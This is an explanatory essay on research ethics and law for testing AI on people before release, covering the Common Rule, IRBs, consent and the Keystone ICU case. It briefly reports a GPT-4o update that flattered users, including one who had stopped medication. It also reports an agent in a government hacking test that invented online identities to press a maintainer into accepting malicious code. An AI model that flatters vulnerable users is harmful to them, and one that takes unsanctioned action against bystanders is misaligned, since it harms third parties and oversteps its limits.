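# When testing AI on people before release should require consent and ethics review

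## How AI is tested on people, and what research ethics protects

Developers, governments and universities test AI systems on people before releasing them. Some of these trials count as research on human subjects. In the United States, that usually means that participants must consent and that an institutional review board (IRB), a committee with the power to refuse, must approve the plan. Other trials treat people in much the same way but are called product development, and nobody reviews them or asks the people involved for consent. Suppose a university and a company each test the same unproven chatbot on people with depression. If the university has federal money for the study, it cannot start until an IRB approves it. The company, testing its own product at its own expense, does not need a board's approval unless the chatbot is a medical product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)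 regulates.

Two events in the spring of 2025 came close to this comparison. In March, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the college's researchers published the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, and reported significant improvements in participants' symptoms. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems through advertisements, screened them, and randomly assigned each to the chatbot or a waitlist (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*).

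In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after testing it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it did so because the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that when one user described having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

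The comparison is imperfect because Dartmouth built Therabot for treatment, while ChatGPT is a general assistant. But OpenAI conceded that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a sample of its users will include people with depression, just as a recruitment campaign will. The steps OpenAI listed for reviewing a new model did not include asking users to agree to a test. Afterwards, OpenAI planned changes that included an opt-in "alpha" phase.

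### The kinds of test and the people in them

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. OpenAI uses its own staff and outsiders for this. The people at risk are the testers, who are often paid and may spend their working hours getting the system to produce material that the finished product should withhold.

Most live experiments on users are A/B tests, which randomly assign ordinary customers to one of two versions of a product during normal use and compare the results. OpenAI runs them after a model has passed its safety checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

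A field trial tests a system in its intended setting, such as with patients in a clinic or citizens dealing with a public office. Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives harsher examples, including trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and mobile operators that offer their African customers to firms wanting to test new financial applications. Whoever runs the place often chooses the technology for the people in the trial, and a refugee who would rather not have an iris scan may have no other way to get paid.

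Sandbox trials are usually field trials in which a company tests its product under agreed conditions and a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. Utah has gone furthest with this in medicine, where the people exposed to the trials are patients. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. State and federal law technically bar AI from handling prescriptions, but according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived those requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. By October four companies had pilots, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

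The newest kind of test gives open internet access to AI agents, systems that pursue a task by themselves over many steps. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm from it. The maintainer was a bystander, someone who is affected by a test but is not a user, a paid tester or an enrolled participant.

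All of these can be pre-deployment tests, meaning trials of a system or version before general release, but the line between testing and deployment is blurry. For the people in OpenAI's A/B test, the new GPT-4o was already deployed, because it was answering their questions. OpenAI began the wider rollout on a Thursday, completed it on the Friday, watched the results over the weekend and started a full rollback on the Monday. Someone who got the update on Thursday was in a staged rollout, which must count as pre-deployment testing for the term to be useful, while someone who got it at the end of Friday was, strictly, a customer using a released product. It is hard to see what difference this made to either of them. Taylor traces this overlap between testing and release to the convention of treating software as in "continual beta", in which a product never quite leaves testing and the company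 learns by watching people use it.

### Where the protections came from

The rules for research on people grew out of abuses by doctors and scientists. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 began as standards for judging those who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps, and became the model for many later codes. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men for four decades. To avoid interrupting the study, the researchers withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available.

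In July 1974 the National Research Act set up a national commission to work out the ethical principles that should govern research on people. Its members spent four days at the Smithsonian's Belmont Conference Center in 1976 and met monthly over nearly four years. Their Belmont Report, dated April 1979, sets out three principles and ties each to a practical requirement (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*).

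Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot fully do so. In practice, it requires informed consent.

Beneficence is an obligation to avoid harm, maximize benefit and minimize risk. It requires investigators to assess risks and benefits systematically before a study begins, to reduce the risks to those the study needs, and to ask whether they need human subjects at all. That last question applies to AI too, since a developer can test a chatbot on many stored or simulated conversations before any customer uses it. OpenAI does this, but in April 2025 none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

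Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. It requires investigators to select people fairly, not because they are easy to reach, easy to manipulate or in no position to object. The Tuskegee study seriously violated this requirement, and trials in refugee camps may violate it too. Companies experiment on chatbot users largely because those users are also easy to reach, but the users stand to gain from a better chatbot, so the case that their selection is unfair is weaker.

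The commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation", because the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and left the matter to a successor body. This gap matters a good deal for AI, because a city that tries an AI system on its residents looks more like a social experiment than a drug trial.

The Belmont principles became a foundation for the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects people in federally supported research. Federal agencies first published the policy in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Whether an activity counts as "research" under the policy depends on its purpose, so a good deal of AI testing falls outside it.

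### Consent, review and minimal risk

Informed consent means that a person voluntarily agrees to take part after learning the study's purpose, procedures and risks, and can withdraw at any time. The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Investigators should give enough information for a "reasonable volunteer", who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their care, to decide whether to join. They are also responsible for making sure the person understands it, since a hurried or disorganised explanation can undermine consent even if it includes every fact. Voluntariness rules out threats, as well as rewards large enough to distort the person's choice.

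Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, consent to a real-world test must be freely given and specific to that test. A person who accepts a company's terms of service when opening an account has hardly agreed to a particular experiment two years later.

Independent review means that people with no stake in a project examine the plan before it starts and can stop it. In the United States this is the job of an IRB, usually called a research ethics committee in other countries. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the online text of the US regulation, requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review except to supply information. The board can approve a study, require changes or turn it down, and the institution's officials cannot approve a study that the board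 has turned down.

OpenAI's internal process lacked this last power. Some of its expert testers had said that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company weighed their unease against the good A/B results and launched the model. An ethics board might well have missed the problem too, since few boards know much about chatbot personalities, but the people with a product to ship would not have made the final decision.

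The criteria for IRB approval concern risks to a study's subjects, and the regulation directs boards to set aside the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. An IRB reviewing a persuasive chatbot would therefore consider how it might affect the participants, but not how it might later affect elections.

The consent and review requirements for a study depend on whether it poses more than minimal risk. A study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort that investigators expect is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A single experienced reviewer can often approve a minimal-risk study without a full board meeting, and the board may be able to waive consent.

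The University of Washington's *Minimal risk* page defines the risks of daily life as those of the general population, whatever the circumstances of the people in the study. Otherwise investigators could expose people to more danger merely because their lives were already dangerous. The standard is also awkward for chatbots. Talking to one is now part of ordinary life, so a trial of a slightly different one seems to be minimal risk almost by definition. That reasoning would have covered the April 2025 update, which OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle. The risk probably was slight for most users, but it may not have been for someone who had just stopped taking medication, and an average over all users would not show that person's risk.

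### One protection without the other

Research that needs ethics review often needs consent too, but US rules treat them as separate requirements. A review board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. A study of many thousands of stored chat logs might qualify.

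A study can also need consent but not review by a full board. This is usually the case when adults agree beforehand to a brief, harmless task, such as playing an online game. Under the Common Rule, some research needs neither safeguard, such as taste tests of wholesome food. Comparing two colours for a chatbot's "send" button is about as minor.

Consent and ethics review guard against different failures. A volunteer can decide whether a risk is worth taking, but usually cannot tell whether the study is well designed or whether a safer design would have answered the same question. A review board can judge the design, but cannot know whether a given person would mind being in the study. A red-teamer under contract, for example, has agreed to the work but may still need someone outside the company to consider how months of it will affect them.

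Utah's prescription pilot drew this sort of objection. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. But in April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board objected that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It said people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals beforehand, because every refill requires a fresh check of doses, side effects and drug interactions. Its letter did not complain about patients' consent. In the pilot's first phase a licensed practitioner still authorises each request, which weakens the board's objection while that phase lasts.

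Researchers cannot get consent from bystanders. AISI could not have asked the software maintainer for permission, because nobody foresaw that an agent would look for one. But someone outside the team could have asked beforehand why the agents needed access to the open internet. AISI has since acknowledged that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

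## How the Common Rule decides what counts as research on people

Suppose a team has built a chatbot that tells people which public benefits they can claim and how to apply. It wants to test the chatbot on 2,000 people who need help with rent, food or disability payments. Half will get the chatbot and half the usual website, and after three months the team will compare how many in each group have successfully claimed benefits. Some of the chatbot's answers will be wrong, and a wrong answer about a deadline could cost someone months of payments.

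Whether the team needs a review board's approval depends on who runs the trial, who pays for it and what they want to learn. The Common Rule is applied in steps, and once an activity falls outside the rule at one step, the later steps don't apply. The same trial could require approval or not depending on whether it is run by a university with a federal grant, a company, or the two together.

### Funding, assurances and the FDA

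The Common Rule applies to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation by any Federal department or agency" that has adopted it, according to the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS oversees much of this research. Agencies have adopted the rule at different times, and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for national service, brought its research under it only in November 2024 (AmeriCorps, 2024).

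A university that wins a grant from one of these agencies for the chatbot trial must give the government an assurance, which is a written promise to follow the rule. Before the study starts, the university must also certify that an IRB has approved it. Institutions file these assurances with HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). The office had 12,533 active assurances in February 2025, according to its *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*.

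A university can hold an assurance and still run studies that the rule does not cover. The assurance form on HHS's website covers only research that a federal agency conducts or supports, which excludes a trial that the university pays for itself. For years, an American institution could tick a box on the form to extend the assurance to all its non-exempt research, whoever funded it, and OHRP could then investigate any of it. OHRP decided to remove the box and planned to update its system in March 2026, according to its *February/March Newsletter* (2026). Universities may still apply the rule to all their research as their own policy, but OHRP will not oversee the studies they add.

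The company pays for its own trial, and a chatbot that explains housing benefits is not a medical product, so neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules apply. (Some federally funded medical trials fall under both sets of rules. The FDA proposed in 2022 to bring its own closer to the Common Rule, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it never finalised the change.)

The federal analysis therefore ends here for the company. The remaining steps are still worth applying to its trial, because a state law can adopt the rule's definitions without its funding condition.

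### The purpose of the trial

The Common Rule defines research as a "systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The chatbot trial is certainly systematic, and calling it a test or an evaluation does not take it outside the definition, which includes both. Whether it counts as research depends on whether the team intends its findings to hold beyond the place or product it studied.

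The university's researchers want to know whether chatbots help people claim benefits, and they intend to publish the answer for other researchers and governments to use, so they are seeking generalizable knowledge. The company would do the same things to the same people to find out whether its own chatbot is good enough to sell, but it can argue that it is only improving a product. Hospitals make a similar argument about quality improvement. Federal officials at first rejected that argument for the Keystone project, in which intensive care units adopted a safety checklist.

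The company's argument is weaker if the company also plans to write a paper on chatbots and benefit claims. The definition doesn't require generalisable knowledge to be the only aim, or even the main one, and under the rule, service programmes may include research.

The rule also excludes four kinds of activity from its definition of research, whatever their purpose: journalism and scholarship about particular people, public health surveillance, the collection of information for criminal justice, and authorised operations in support of national security. None of these covers the benefits chatbot, but an agency that tested an AI system on travellers at a border might be able to use the national security exclusion, even if the government paid for the whole test.

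HHS's outside advisers, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), considered how the definition applies to AI in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). The committee accepted the argument that collecting data purely to train or validate an algorithm is not designed to produce generalizable knowledge, but only if the algorithm will never run on anything except the original dataset. If developers intend the tool for a broader community, or for data that nobody has collected yet, the committee thought the work was directly akin to developing a diagnostic test and wanted it to have the same degree of regulatory oversight.

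On that reading the company's trial is research too, because the company hopes to sell the chatbot to people far beyond the first 2,000. But the same is true of nearly every product test. A shop that tries a new checkout page on some customers wants to know how later customers will respond to it, and few people would call that research on human subjects. SACHRP's analogy is more convincing for datasets and diagnostic tools, which it had in mind. On a narrower reading, knowledge about one product isn't generalizable, however many people go on to use it. SACHRP only gives advice, so a review board can still take the narrower view.

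### Who is a subject

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through "intervention or interaction". A living person is also a subject if the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them.

Intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes. Giving 1,000 claimants a chatbot instead of a website is an intervention, so they are subjects even if the researchers never learn their names. The 1,000 who keep the website are also subjects, whether the team asks them what they claimed or looks it up in identifiable records. The same people are subjects whether the university or the company runs the trial, provided that the company's trial counts as research.

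A trial can also harm people who are not its subjects. If a mother misses a payment because of the chatbot, her children lose out too, but they are not subjects because the investigators have obtained no information about them. SACHRP acknowledged that the regulations do not explicitly protect such people.

Much AI development involves no contact with anyone. Suppose another team trains a new model on the 2,000 stored conversations. The people who wrote them are subjects only if the conversations are private and identifiable, meaning the researchers know or can readily work out who wrote them. People asking about benefits tend to type their names, addresses and illnesses, so the conversations would usually be both private and identifiable at first.

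SACHRP's advice counts against an argument some developers might make, that their work is not "about" these people because they only want to learn general patterns. The committee considered researchers who collect pictures of faces from websites to study faces in general. It concluded that the drafters had not meant anyone to ask whether such research is "about" the people pictured, and that asking would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. In an earlier version, dated July 2022 and also on HHS's website, the committee wrote that people whose identifiable private information goes into AI research "should be considered human subjects".

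Deciding what counts as identifiable is harder. Even after a researcher deletes the names from a conversation, someone might be able to identify the writer by combining the remaining details with other data. The 2018 rule required federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years after that. By October 2022, SACHRP was calling the re-examination overdue.

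### What is exempt

Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. The most important exemption for AI covers the reuse of existing information if it is publicly available or if the researchers record it so that they cannot readily identify anyone. The team training a model on old conversations could use this exemption once it had removed the identifying details. The Congressional Research Service adds that reuse of health information is also exempt where HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, already governs it.

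SACHRP thought the reuse exemption could cover much of AI research and was uneasy about that, because the exemption dates from before such research was common. Patients have to disclose private facts to get medical care, and they never chose to contribute to an AI system. The committee concluded that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved. It thought that even the studies that did need review would probably count as minimal risk and very likely qualify for a waiver of consent.

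The rules discussed so far concern stored data, but the trial is live. An exemption for surveys would cover a questionnaire about the chatbot, but not giving people the chatbot to use. Another covers brief, harmless behavioural interventions with adults who agree in advance, but this trial gives people advice about their income for three months, and bad advice can harm them. A further exemption, for federally backed studies of public benefit programmes, could free even this trial from review if a federal agency supported it for that purpose. We assume here that it does not apply.

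### What the review board must find

The university's trial therefore needs approval from an IRB. The board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks through sound design, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the trial may produce. It must also find that they will select people fairly, seek and document consent (unless the board waives it) and protect privacy. Where appropriate, the plan must provide for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe.

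For the benefits chatbot, the board might require an experienced adviser to read a sample of the answers every week, with the power to stop the trial if too many are wrong. It might also require that everyone keep access to the ordinary website and a telephone line. The rule also calls for additional safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, including economically disadvantaged people. Many of the 2,000 would fit that description, so the board might object to a large payment for taking part.

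The board would also have to decide whether the trial is minimal risk, given that people already get wrong advice about benefits from websites and officials. It could reasonably find that the trial adds to the chance of someone missing the rent, which is a serious harm for a person with no savings. Even if the risk were minimal, the researchers would struggle to justify waiving consent, since they could ask for it on the chatbot's opening screen.

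The board considers a narrower range of harms than benefits. A consent form must describe the foreseeable risks to the subject, but it must describe benefits "to the subject or to others". SACHRP pointed out that this favours AI research because, in its view, the most important harms of that research fall on groups rather than individual subjects.

### When the university and the company work together

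Suppose the university has a federal grant for the trial, and the company supplies and runs the chatbot. The rule defines an institution as "any public or private entity", which includes companies. If the company's engineers handle participants' identifiable conversations for the study, the company is taking part in federally supported research and has to meet the rule's requirements. It does not need its own IRB, because it can rely on the university's under a written agreement. OHRP also offers a sample agreement that a university can use to extend its assurance to individual outside collaborators.

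Now suppose the company pays for the trial, without federal money, and runs it on its own customers. It removes the identifying details and gives the results to professors at the university, who analyse them and write the paper. The professors have not interacted with the customers or received identifiable information about them, so under the rule's definition they have no human subjects. No board had to see the plan, even though the 2,000 people went through the same trial and the findings were published under the university's name.

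In 2012, Facebook experimented with the emotional content of users' news feeds. Cornell researchers helped design the study, but the university's IRB concluded that they were not engaged in human-subjects research, because Facebook had run the experiment and held the data. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, called this sort of arrangement "IRB laundering". A university and a company can apparently avoid review by dividing the work carefully.

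### The gap for companies and the states that narrow it

In its 2011 plans for reforming the Common Rule, HHS listed as a problem that federal protections covered only studies that certain agencies funded or that involved FDA-regulated products. It proposed covering every study at any American institution that receives some federal funding for research on people. That would have brought in the university's self-funded trial, but not a trial run by a company that takes no federal research money. The 2018 text still covers only research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate.

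One argument for leaving companies out of the Common Rule is that the government can attach conditions to its own grants without claiming the power to license every experiment in the country. Another is that consumer protection law already applies to harmful products. But that law mostly takes effect after people have been harmed, and the 2,000 claimants face the same risk whoever funds the test.

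States can go further, because the Common Rule leaves in place any state law that gives people more protection. Maryland has gone furthest, with a 2002 statute that requires all research on human subjects there to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it. The funding step therefore doesn't matter in Maryland, but the other steps still apply. If some of the company's 2,000 users lived in Maryland, the company would need an IRB's approval unless it could show that its trial was not research or was exempt.

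In 2014 Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, who both taught law at the University of Maryland, argued that the statute covered experiments by Facebook and by the dating site OkCupid. OkCupid had told some users that they were good matches for people whom its own formula rated as poor matches. Both companies had changed what users saw to measure the effect, and both had presented the results as findings about human behaviour. They argued that this was research on human subjects under the federal definitions, so Maryland law required review and informed consent, which the terms of service did not provide.

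They took the argument to Maryland's attorney general, who can ask a court to stop unlawful research. The state is not known to have sued either company, so the argument remains untested in court. It looks strong against Facebook, which published its results in a scientific journal, but weaker against a company that uses unpublished results only to adjust a product. If so, the law gives companies an unfortunate reason not to publish.

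Other states' laws protect people less in this kind of test. California's statute on human experimentation concerns medical experiments, so it would not cover a test of advice about benefits. Virginia's law is broader but exempts research already subject to federal rules. Removing OHRP's tick-box may therefore put some university research there back under state law. When a member of the public raised this, OHRP replied that it had delayed the change to give institutions time to coordinate with their legislatures.

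### The planned revision

HHS is considering another revision of the rule, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, to reduce the burden on investigators, boards and institutions while upholding protections for subjects. Its examples are clearer terminology, wider exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities", and more flexibility in reviewing trivial changes to a study's plan.

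The revision also appears in the government's 2026 regulatory agenda, which lists actions that agencies expect to take within twelve months. LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026) dates the agenda to 3 July. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) lists the revision as "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight", with the status "Proposed Rule Stage". Agencies normally send important proposals to the White House for review before publishing them. In late October 2026, the revision was not among the 173 entries on the White House's list of rules awaiting review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*.

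The proposal was still unpublished on 20 September, when Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, attacked it as a favour to private industry. According to the HHS agenda entry Gill quotes, the proposal aims to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities". Gill also reports that the department wants to redefine "undue influence". A narrower definition could weaken safeguards for people like the benefits claimants, but without the proposed text nobody outside government can tell whether the definition will be narrower or which studies HHS will consider low-risk.

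Wider exemptions would not affect the company, which is already outside the rule. They could release some of the university's AI studies from review, which would narrow the difference between the two by reducing protection for the university's participants. The plan for trivial changes also matters for AI, because developers often update a model during a trial, and even an apparently minor update, like GPT-4o's in April 2025, can change how a chatbot treats people.

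## The Keystone ICU checklist and the line between quality improvement and research

Sorting activities by their purpose goes back to the Belmont Report, which opens by separating research from medical practice. Practice means interventions designed solely to improve the well-being of an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research is designed to test a hypothesis and add to generalizable knowledge, usually under a formal protocol. A surgeon who picks the operation that seems best for a patient is practising medicine, but one who gives alternate patients one of two operations to learn which works better is doing research and needs an ethics board's permission.

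*The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) traces how the national commission behind the report arrived at this boundary. In 1973 Jay Katz, one of the founders of bioethics, told a Senate subcommittee that doctors were increasingly labelling studies as therapy because the guidelines at the time did not cover therapy. Congress then asked the commission to find the boundary. Robert Levine, who advised the commission's members, began by telling them that nobody could divide medicine cleanly into research and practice, but they went ahead and divided it in February 1976.

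The commissioners separated research from ordinary practice partly for political reasons. Robert Cooke, a commissioner, said that Congress would never have created a commission with power over ordinary medicine, because organised medicine would have made such a fuss. Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the commission's staff, suspected that Congress had assumed research was more dangerous than normal care. He and others thought that some untested treatments in ordinary practice might be riskier than a well-designed study. The boundary therefore reflects the limits of the commission's authority and is a poor guide to risk. The commissioners also coined the phrase "generalizable knowledge", with little debate, to distinguish scientific knowledge from what a doctor learns about one patient.

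Quality improvement doesn't fit either half of this scheme. *The Ethics of Using QI Methods to Improve Health Care Quality* (Baily, Bottrell and colleagues, 2006), published by the Hastings Center bioethics institute, defines it as systematic, data-guided activity meant to improve care immediately in particular settings. A hospital might find that its nurses give antibiotics late, change the routine, and check whether the delays shrink. The change affects everyone on the ward, including future patients, rather than just one patient. The hospital isn't looking for a general truth about antibiotics, but it does have a hypothesis of sorts and a before-and-after comparison, and if the new routine works, other hospitals will want to hear about it.

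Federal agencies already disagreed about such cases before Keystone. Baily and colleagues describe a kidney specialist who co-wrote an article in 2000 about improving dialysis for Medicare patients. A Medicare official had told him that the project was quality improvement and that his university's IRB had no authority over it. The university later audited its staff's publications, found the article and asked OHRP, which replied that the project was research on human subjects. The agencies had still not resolved the disagreement in 2006.

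### The project in Michigan

A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cited an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units (ICUs), with up to 28,000 deaths. Doctors already knew how to prevent many of these infections. Pronovost's team chose five procedures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing catheters the patient no longer needs.

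Getting busy people to do all five every time was the hard part. Peter Pronovost, an anaesthesiologist at Johns Hopkins University, worked on this with the Michigan Health & Hospital Association, whose Keystone ICU project began in October 2003. Each unit named at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders. Staff put the supplies on a single cart and worked through a checklist, and except in emergencies they stopped a colleague who skipped a step. They discussed removing catheters on daily rounds and regularly received their unit's infection figures. The checklist was one part of a larger intervention, which also included a general safety programme, a sheet of daily goals, and measures against pneumonia in patients on ventilators.

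The analysis covered 103 of the 108 units that agreed to take part, and these had 85% of Michigan's ICU beds. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day) to zero within three months, and stayed there for the rest of the 18-month study. The mean also fell, from 7.7 to 1.4, which matters because the median can be zero even when the worse half of the units have many infections. Using a statistical model, the team estimated a 66% reduction.

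The Keystone ICU study was not randomized. Every unit wanted the intervention and chose when to start, so the team compared infection rates before and after, without a control group. The team did not check whether staff followed the procedures, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they had started the intervention immediately. This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would give, although Pronovost and colleagues pointed out that infections had not fallen in the same way outside Michigan. However, a randomized trial would have required the researchers to withhold the intervention temporarily, which they did not do.

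The Common Rule could apply to the project because the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality paid for most of it. Johns Hopkins' IRB received Pronovost's application in September 2003. He had asked for the exemption for studies of public programmes, but the board gave him the one for existing records, which a developer might use today to train a model on old conversations. The board did not require consent from patients or staff.

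### What OHRP objected to

According to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*, someone who had read about the results complained to OHRP that the researchers had gone ahead without IRB review or their subjects' consent.

On 19 July 2007 OHRP told Johns Hopkins that the project was non-exempt research on human subjects and that no board had properly reviewed it. The exemption for existing records could not apply because the records did not exist when the board considered the application. Hospitals collected them between March 2004 and September 2005. The team had also tested an intervention in working ICUs, not just studied records. OHRP also found that Johns Hopkins had not made sure that the other institutions held assurances. Since the study was not exempt, the consent requirements had applied, and nobody had met them. OHRP counted the patients, doctors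 and nurses as subjects.

The word "checklist" does not appear in that letter. OHRP's finding covers the general safety programme, the data on patients exposed to the interventions, and the surveys of hospital staff. OHRP asked for a plan of corrective action by the end of August. It did not tell any hospital to stop using a checklist or to stop washing hands.

The institutions halted the project themselves. By 6 November, when OHRP wrote again, Johns Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend all activities related to the project until its IRB approved them, and he had confirmed that data collection had stopped. The Michigan association had told its hospitals to do the same, as OHRP acknowledged in a letter to the association that day. O'Reilly (2008) reported that OHRP had ordered the hospitals to stop collecting data. That is closer to the truth than most accounts, but OHRP's letters to Johns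 Hopkins contain findings and deadlines, not an order to stop. The findings presumably left the institutions little choice.

Johns Hopkins also began auditing its other federally funded quality improvement projects and rewrote its policy on them to state that evaluating an established programme in order to improve it is not research on human subjects. OHRP replied that this "is not always true".

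The public dispute began on 30 December, when the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande attacked OHRP in the New York Times. Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* quotes him as saying the agency had found that introducing a checklist and tracking the results without written consent from each patient and health care provider was a violation. The American Hospital Association and the Leapfrog Group, which campaigns for safer hospitals, protested to the health secretary. OHRP answered on 15 January that any hospital could adopt a checklist to improve its care without considering the research rules.

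OHRP closed the case on 14 February 2008. By then Michigan's hospitals were using the procedures only for patient care and sending Johns Hopkins only de-identified data, so OHRP agreed that the university was no longer doing research on human subjects. OHRP did not withdraw its findings about the original study, so this was only partly the climbdown that critics took it for. But the whole affair looks rather unnecessary, because OHRP also said that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review by a single reviewer and for a waiver of consent. With that waiver, Johns Hopkins could have run the same project lawfully without asking patients for consent, but its IRB had used the wrong exemption in 2003.

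### Whether OHRP was right

OHRP had plenty of evidence that Keystone was research. The researchers had written hypotheses into their applications, ticked the box for human-subjects research on the grant form, and called the procedures a "study intervention" in print. Koski (2008), in *Tipping Point, Over the Top, or Just Noncompliance as Usual?*, defended the office he had once directed and said that Gawande had got the facts wrong. According to Koski, Pronovost himself agreed that the project was research as OHRP defined it and that the regulations called for IRB review.

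OHRP's claim in January that the intervention "had not previously been proven" is more doubtful. Each of the five procedures had good evidence behind it, and earlier studies, most of them in single hospitals, had already reduced infections. But nobody knew how far a whole state could reduce them.

Franklin Miller and Ezekiel Emanuel, bioethicists at the National Institutes of Health, treated Keystone as research and asked whether it needed consent. Respectful Insolence's *When human subjects protection stifles innovation, part II* (2008) reproduces long passages of their commentary in the New England Journal of Medicine. They argued that consent is meant to protect people from research risks they have not accepted and to respect their choices. None of the procedures was experimental, and the hospitals could have introduced them without a study, under the patients' general consent to treatment.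 The only part that was purely research was counting infections, which could not hurt a patient. Asking for consent was also impractical, because a unit adopts routines such as handwashing for everyone in it, and it is hard to see how one patient could opt out.

This seems right about the patients, but it leaves out the staff. Under the project, a nurse could stop a doctor in the middle of a procedure, and an employer who learned which doctors skipped steps could fire them. The danger was small because Pronovost's team analysed infections only by unit and did not record who inserted the catheters. Other researchers might design a study differently, so a reviewer ought to check for such protections.

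Mary Ann Baily, who had led the Hastings Center project, argued in the same issue of the journal that rules meant to protect people were putting them at risk by imposing heavy requirements on activities that posed little or no danger. She thought that if a sophisticated IRB and its regulator could not agree on what the rules meant, the rules were at fault. Pronovost later told the journalist Vida Foubister that a great deal of quality improvement had stalled while hospitals tried to understand the IRB issue. He gave no figures, but this is plausible, since some of the Michigan hospitals had no IRB to ask.

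*Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2011) compares Keystone with NEXUS, an earlier British trial of ways to reduce the number of X-rays that family doctors ordered for knees and lower backs. Researchers randomly assigned 244 practices to receive feedback on their requests, educational messages, both or neither. A research ethics committee approved the trial without requiring consent from doctors or patients. The researchers told the doctors that a trial was under way, and fewer than five out of more than 1,000 complained. The messages reduced requests by 20%. NEXUS was more plainly an experiment than Keystone, but it needed only ethics review and a notice to doctors. Johns Hopkins could probably have run Keystone on similar terms in 2003 if its board had reviewed the study properly and waived consent.

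### Tests for telling the two apart

David Casarett, Jason Karlawish and Jeremy Sugarman had proposed two criteria in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2000. A quality project should count as research if most of its patients are not expected to benefit directly from the knowledge it produces, or if it imposes extra risks or burdens on them to make the results generalizable. Keystone imposed no such risks or burdens. It is harder to say whether its patients benefited from the knowledge. They benefited from cleaner catheters, but most must have left intensive care long before anyone analysed the figures. If the first criterion is read strictly, nearly every hospital quality project is research.

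According to Foubister, the Hastings Center report says a project probably involves research if it tests new treatments, assigns patients at random, delays feedback to avoid biasing the results, brings in researchers from outside the care team, or takes money or substantial help from outside. Keystone had outside researchers and outside money but none of the other features, which are the ones that affect what happens to a patient.

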